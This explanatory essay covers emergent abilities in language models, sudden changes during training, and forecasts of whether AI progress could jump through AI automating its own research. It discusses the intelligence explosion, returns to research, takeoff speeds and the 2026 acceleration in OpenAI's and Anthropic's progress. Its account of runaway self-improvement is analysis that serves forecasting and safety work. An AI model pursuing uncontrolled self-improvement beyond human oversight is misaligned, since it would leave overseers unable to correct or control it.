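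Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that real tokens are not independent, so they tested the idea on GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems. When they scored answers by the number of wrong tokens, instead of by whether the whole answer was right, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a multiple-choice answer either full marks or none.

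### What users need, and what forecasters need

Wei and colleagues had noted in 2022 that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains. But Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often need the whole answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and a close answer like 37 is no use to them. He added that on one task, converting words from the phonetic alphabet, even the loss curve had a large kink.

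The first point is right, and it matters more for longer tasks. If a job takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of jobs. At 99.9 percent, it finishes 90 percent. A model can therefore become useful abruptly without any abrupt change inside it, and that jump in usefulness matters to an employer or a safety regulator as much as a true transition would.

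Wei also objected that nobody had yet used a smooth measure on small models to predict a jump in larger ones. The computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when.

Some of the Stanford team later found out why multiple-choice scores are so hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed single questions through each stage of scoring, using five families of models. On a set of science questions, they first measured the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer. For about 90 percent of questions, this rose with compute, with a correlation above 0.75. Once they compared the right answer with the wrong options, the correlation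 was that strong for only about 40 percent of questions, because the probabilities of the wrong options also shift as models grow. Switching to the Brier score, a smoother measure based on the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, did not restore the strong correlation, which shows that a smooth metric can still be hard to predict.

### Thresholds in loss

Other evidence suggests that some thresholds remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text and tested them on twelve tasks. On eight tasks, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems, each in both languages,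 models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the exam questions with two continuous measures, the Brier score and the probability of the correct option, and the threshold remained. Snell, Wallace and colleagues also found a threshold in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), using a probability-based measure on two sets of questions. One possible reason is that a model can learn that the answer must be A, B, C or D before it learns anything about which letter is right. Learning the format raises the probability of all four letters equally, including the correct one.

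In these experiments, models with the same loss scored about the same regardless of size, so loss was a better control parameter than size. This helps explain why a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, trained on more text, could beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on one of the exams. But the figure of 2.2 doesn't apply to other models, because loss also depends on the training text and on how a developer splits it into tokens.

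If the threshold is real, it resembles heated iron losing its magnetism more than water boiling, since scores climb from chance without jumping. The apparent threshold could also be part of a smooth curve whose early rise is too small to see. Snell and colleagues fitted a line with a sharp bend because they wanted to locate the start of the improvement. They noted that an exponential curve, which has no bend, had described average performance well in earlier work.

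### Sudden change during training

Researchers can take measurements at much closer intervals by saving copies of one model as it trains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes two well-studied cases.

The first is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a part of a model that uses earlier tokens to help predict the next one. Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head uses the earlier A B C to make C more likely. Catherine Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads formed in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training in the models they studied. To measure how much context improved a model's predictions, they subtracted its loss on the 50th token of a passage from its loss on the 500th. This measure improved sharply in the same window, while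 the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

To test whether induction heads cause this ability or only appear alongside it, Olsson's team changed the models' architecture. An induction head normally depends on another head, in an earlier layer, that keeps track of which token came before each position. The researchers built that step into the attention calculation, a change they called a "smeared key". Single-layer models, which normally never learn to use context in this way, then learned to do so, and deeper models went through the transition earlier. This is good evidence that the heads produce the ability.

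The components need not change suddenly. In controlled experiments in 2024, Aaditya Singh and colleagues found that many attention heads gradually became induction-like and that their contributions were mostly additive, with the sharp improvement appearing only in the combined result. Conversely, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models learn many small skills abruptly, common ones early and rare ones late, and that these steps add up to a smooth loss curve.

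The other case is grokking, which researchers usually study in small networks that learn clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network soon gets every sum in its training set right but does no better than chance on new ones. After a long plateau, it rapidly starts getting new sums right. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a trained network used a method based on trigonometry, then looked for that method in copies saved earlier in training. The method had been developing throughout the plateau, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped when the method was complete and training removed the memorised answers.

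A later explanation is that the two methods compete. Training of this kind penalises large parameters, and the general method works with smaller ones, so it eventually dominates. This explanation correctly predicted a reverse effect, in which a network loses its ability to generalise. But Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the numerical results apply to large language models, which train on far more data and repeat it far less.

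### Transitions in the strict sense

A sudden change in one training run can't establish a phase transition in the strict sense, because it doesn't show whether the change gets sharper as models grow. Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" more broadly, for any change in kind, without assuming it is discontinuous.

Theoretical work on grokking comes closest to a phase transition in the strict sense. Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel analysed a simplified two-layer network and found two stable states, one that memorises and one that generalises. As training conditions change, the generalising state becomes the more stable one, and the network jumps to it. This jump is a first-order transition, like boiling, but only in an idealised model.

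Recent experiments on language models support weaker conclusions. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and tracked the length, variety and spelling of its words. Early in training, its output changed from random fragments to coherent words at a distinct point that was not visible in the loss curve. Hong and Hong argue that this change cannot be an effect of scoring because their measures are continuous. But a word is spelled correctly only if every letter is right, so the arithmetic of *p*<sup>10</sup> applies here. If the chance of getting each letter right rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of correct five-letter words rises from 8 to 33 to 77 percent. The experiment shows a rapid change in a single small model but does not establish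 a strict phase transition.

In 2026, Kangaslahti and colleagues avoided this problem with POLCA, a method that tracks the loss on single training examples. They found groups of examples that a model learned abruptly, at identifiable moments, with no matching change in the overall loss curve. This is better evidence that some learning is sudden whatever the metric, but it isn't evidence of a phase transition in the strict sense.

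In 2025 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used a measure from a mathematical theory of learning to estimate how far a model's parameters can vary without making its loss much worse. The measure changed at the same points in training as known changes in the model's structure. This match in timing suggests real internal reorganisation, but it isn't enough to establish a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

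### Forecasting a new ability

Snell and colleagues asked whether someone who has only models that fail a task can predict when larger ones will succeed. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a higher loss, meaning that weaker models can do it, and that more examples move the threshold further. They described it with the formula

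E(D) = k(log D)<sup>α</sup> + C

where E is the loss at which scores start to improve, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the data. After measuring the threshold for several values of D, they extended the curve back to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt. The result is a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

They fitted the formula to models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the strongest of the small models to see how early the forecast would have worked. It worked with about a quarter of the necessary compute on exam questions and school mathematics, but it needed about half on common-sense questions and grammar.

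A warning that covers a fourfold increase in compute is useful but short. PaLM's largest version used about eight times the compute of the next one down, so a developer could pass the threshold in a single step. Forecasting is much easier once an ability has started to appear, and OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's scores from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Snell and colleagues also chose tasks on which larger models were already known to succeed, so their results don't show how often the method would predict abilities that never appear. Case studies of early warnings in nature have the same weakness. The team made one real forecast, that Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, but they had no model of that size to test it on.

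Changes inside a model might give earlier warning. One language model developed attention patterns that follow grammar before its scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement. But Barez and colleagues find that nearly all such evidence is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, work out what to measure, and then look for it in saved copies from earlier in training. A developer watching for a new and dangerous ability would have no finished mechanism to study.

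Researchers have made advance forecasts for narrower questions, such as which passages a model will memorise. Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) also predicted how often rare harmful answers would occur across up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested, but this concerned heavier use of an existing model, not a new ability in a larger one. A precursor that predicts an ability in one training run may fail to predict it in the next. When Oskar van der Wal and colleagues (2025) repeated training from different random starting points, abilities usually appeared at similar stages, but a few runs differed substantially.

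## Will AI progress jump?

AI progress as a whole might suddenly speed up, perhaps because AI systems take over the research that improves them. People use "jump" to mean three different things. A discontinuity is a sudden change in a measure's level, far beyond what its past trend predicted. A trend break is a lasting change in the measure's slope, whether or not its level also jumps. A change in kind happens when AI systems become able to do something that earlier systems couldn't do at all, which can occur while every measure stays on trend.

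### The chain-reaction argument

The mathematician Alan Turing compared minds to nuclear piles in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". In a pile below the critical size, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a larger pile, the disturbance grows. Turing thought most human minds were sub-critical, producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea presented to them. He thought a few were super-critical and could turn a single idea into a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be super-critical too. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could do the same in turn, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

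Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, used this comparison in a 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". His example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. When it ran, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI whose improvements each trigger 0.9994 further improvements is very different from one whose improvements each trigger 1.0006. By the arithmetic of chain reactions, the first stops after about 1,700 improvements on average, while the second can continue until it reaches an outside limit. He warned against judging the speed of a self-improving AI by the speed of the human research that came before it.

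Fermi's team also predicted, to within about a layer, when the reactor's chain reaction would sustain itself. They counted neutrons as the pile grew, plotted a quantity that would reach zero at the critical size, and extended the line to zero.

### Returns to research

For AI, the closest equivalent is a number called r, the returns to research. Let R be all the research done so far and A the level of the software it has produced:

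A = R<sup>r</sup>

Each doubling of R then doubles the software r times. Now suppose AI does all the research, and that software twice as good does it twice as fast:

dR/dt = A

If r is below 1, growth slows. At exactly 1 it is exponential, with a constant doubling time, and above 1 it accelerates. Doubling A requires multiplying R by 2<sup>1/r</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long as the last. That is about 13 percent less time when r is 1.25, and about 19 percent more when r is 0.8. If the first doubling takes a year, the totals are:

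| Doublings | Years at r = 0.8 | Years at r = 1 | Years at r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 24.6 | 10 | 5.8 |

The value r = 1 is a critical point, but nothing jumps when a system passes it. After two doublings, an observer would see a difference of only a few months, which noisy data could easily hide. At r = 1.25, the formula reaches infinity after 7.7 years. In reality, something the model leaves out, such as the supply of chips, would slow growth before then.

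Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) found about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records, and less certain values above 1 for some other software. For AI software, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) used a middle estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range is too wide for the model to show whether growth would accelerate.

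It also assumes that researchers need only better software, but they need computing power for experiments too. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from leading AI companies to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. Labour replaced it easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier.

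The technologist Ramez Naam made a sceptical case in two blog posts in 2014. He argued that the difficulty of designing a mind probably rises faster than its intelligence. If the work rises with the square of intelligence, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. He also observed that companies such as Intel already use computers to design better computers, without runaway growth.

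The square is only an assumption, and the chip industry is a weaker example than it looks. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that research effort on chips had grown 18-fold since the early 1970s, or about 7 percent a year, while chip density grew about 35 percent a year. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research, which would put r near 5. People still did most of the research, and better chips did not produce more people, so chip progress did not run away. An AI that can do the research would remove that limit, so Naam's second argument is strongest while AI only assists.

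### Christiano's case for continuous progress

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known argument against a sudden jump in AI progress in his essay "Takeoff Speeds" (2018). Many people are trying to build useful AI, so before anyone builds a system that does something extremely well, someone will probably build one that does it a little worse. By the same reasoning, AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, and will already have changed the world by the time the great version arrives.

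One objection is that human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet humans have taken over the planet. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they are unlikely to miss an easy and enormous improvement for long. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether people looking for such improvements can see them in advance.

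Christiano predicted a "slow takeoff", meaning that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The world economy now takes decades to double, so even this "slow" takeoff would be a drastic break from the trend.

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that people can usually find a smooth curve in hindsight, and that such curves had not let anyone foresee the developments that mattered. The two looked for a prediction they disagreed on and chose whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave this about an 8 percent chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

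That favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence. DeepMind's systems had missed gold by a single point the year before, so the gold result isn't clear evidence of a discontinuity. Progress was faster than Christiano expected, but it included an intermediate step of the kind he had described.

### Jumps in past technologies

Past technologies offer a rough guide to how often progress jumps. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, collected cases in which people suspected a sudden advance. For each one, the researchers fitted a trend to earlier records and calculated how many years the new record would have taken at the old rate of progress. They found ten events with a robust jump of more than 100 years on at least one measure, and 53 others with smaller or less certain jumps.

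One of the ten was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which cut the time to send a message across the ocean from more than a week by ship to hours. Another was the atomic bomb, which delivered several thousand years of progress in explosive energy per kilogram. But it did not clearly make explosive energy cheaper, so even in this extreme case, whether there was a jump depends on the measure.

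The team searched for suspected jumps, so its counts don't measure what share of all technologies have them. They do show that large discontinuities happen, but are uncommon enough for a forecaster to want a specific reason before predicting one. The survey is less useful for judging the chain-reaction argument, because a chain reaction can produce a trend break without any jump in level.

### OpenAI's loss curve

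In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reported the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), who work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted the figures with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and by about 0.156 per year after it, roughly seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the lines give ratios from four to ten.

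This is a trend break, with no jump in level between the fitted lines. But the steeper line covers less than a year, and a single large improvement spread over several releases would look much the same.

Pachocki also linked abilities to levels of loss. GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but takes about one at the new rate. Falling from 0.76 into the 0.68 to 0.70 range would take five or six months instead of about three years. If loss falls faster, qualitatively new abilities could therefore arrive much sooner, even if each appears at exactly the loss he expects.

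Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). He is right about the 0.76 figure, which Pachocki published after the results in mathematics. Predicting "transformative" abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 is a real forecast, but "transformative" is too vague to test well. A more informative forecast would name a task that current models fail and the loss at which they should succeed.

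### Equal loss, unequal ability

OpenAI's models also show that loss alone doesn't determine what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between about 0.902 and 0.904, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137.

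An ability such as research mathematics is unlikely to have a fixed threshold in loss, mainly because of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. This stage brought large gains in ability with almost no change in loss, so better later training could produce the same ability at a higher loss. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss scored about the same, but those models had not gone through reinforcement learning.

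In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the size of this effect. He used loss and release date to predict the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over that period, so about half of their progress would have happened without any fall in loss. The uncertainty range for that share is 35 to 75 percent, and the share may differ for closed models like OpenAI's.

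If loss and ability can move separately, a break in one needn't appear in the other. ECI has no matching break in early 2026, and neither does METR's capability index, used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested an explanation in a research note of 5 December, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, and both indices let them use it freely. Getting better at using it could have raised models' scores while loss was nearly flat.

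Their explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits Kaplan's figures. If it is right, OpenAI's progress came mostly from later training until 2025 and then more from pretraining, while the total rose fairly steadily. Someone who looked only at loss would see a sharp break, even though overall progress had changed much less.

### Is the break in loss real?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve partly reflects how the company measured it. One concern is that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a test made of code without making them better at everything else. Ivanov's results count against this, because his main result changed little whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of other material. But he didn't use OpenAI's models or test for a break in 2026.

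OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change would make GPT-4o look worse relative to GPT-4 than it was. That could make the years before 2026 look too flat and exaggerate the sevenfold ratio, but it couldn't produce a steep fall two years later. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's test sample is small but doubts that the shape is an artefact. The fall in 2026 is probably real, but its size relative to earlier years is less certain.

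### A backlog of human research

The break could also come from ordinary research that OpenAI had been unable to use. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the break coincides with Spud, a model from around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply its accumulated ideas and unused computing power within months.

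Anthropic's loss curve gives the backlog explanation some support. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the break is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept improving while OpenAI's was nearly flat. METR found that research at Anthropic had accelerated greatly, so if AI assistance were the main cause of OpenAI's break, Anthropic's should be at least as clear. The two companies use different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Even so, a backlog explains OpenAI's break at least as well as AI speeding up research does.

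### AI speeding up research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence for faster research. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI doing research, and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

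Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it has several plausible interpretations. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that METR could not publish Anthropic's assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms. One of the Anthropic researchers METR quoted preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

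The public evidence can be read as a single jump in AI progress or as a jump followed by faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could fit a single step up with Claude Mythos, a new and larger model family, and no change in slope, but he thinks Anthropic's internal models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted the same chart with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards. In that fit, the slope increased by a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7, and the jump accounted for part of the apparent doubling. A jump raises forecasts for all later years by the same amount, while a steeper slope raises them by more each year.

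The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, based on separating the ECI records by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so a doubling doesn't require AI to do the research.

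That is a serious alternative explanation for Anthropic's scores, although METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not see. It can't explain OpenAI's break in 2026, because reinforcement learning barely changes loss. The 2024 acceleration is not certain either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it on three measures but not on a fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. *General capability and capabilities generally* raises the possibility that ECI and another popular index share an artefact, because people design tests in response to the models they have.

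### A single boost or a continuing one

Even if METR is right that AI has doubled the pace of research, that doesn't establish a chain reaction. Suppose AI tools doubled the speed of research once and never improved again, while staff and computing power kept growing as before. In the r model, the rate of progress depends on new research relative to all the research done so far. That rate would double at first, then drift back towards its old value as the total caught up, leaving AI at a higher level than on the old trend but improving no faster in the long run. A lasting trend break requires tools that keep improving, and for growth to accelerate from AI's work alone, r must also be above 1.

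Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the trend in Anthropic's internal figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His forecast depends on the last parts of the job being no harder to automate than the first.

OpenAI's next models should help distinguish between the explanations. If a backlog caused the break, the fall in loss should slow once the company has used up its stored ideas and spare computing power. If AI research is the main cause, the steep fall should continue or get steeper without a matching increase in staff or computing power. Outsiders would need OpenAI to publish its staff and computing power alongside each new loss figure to check this.
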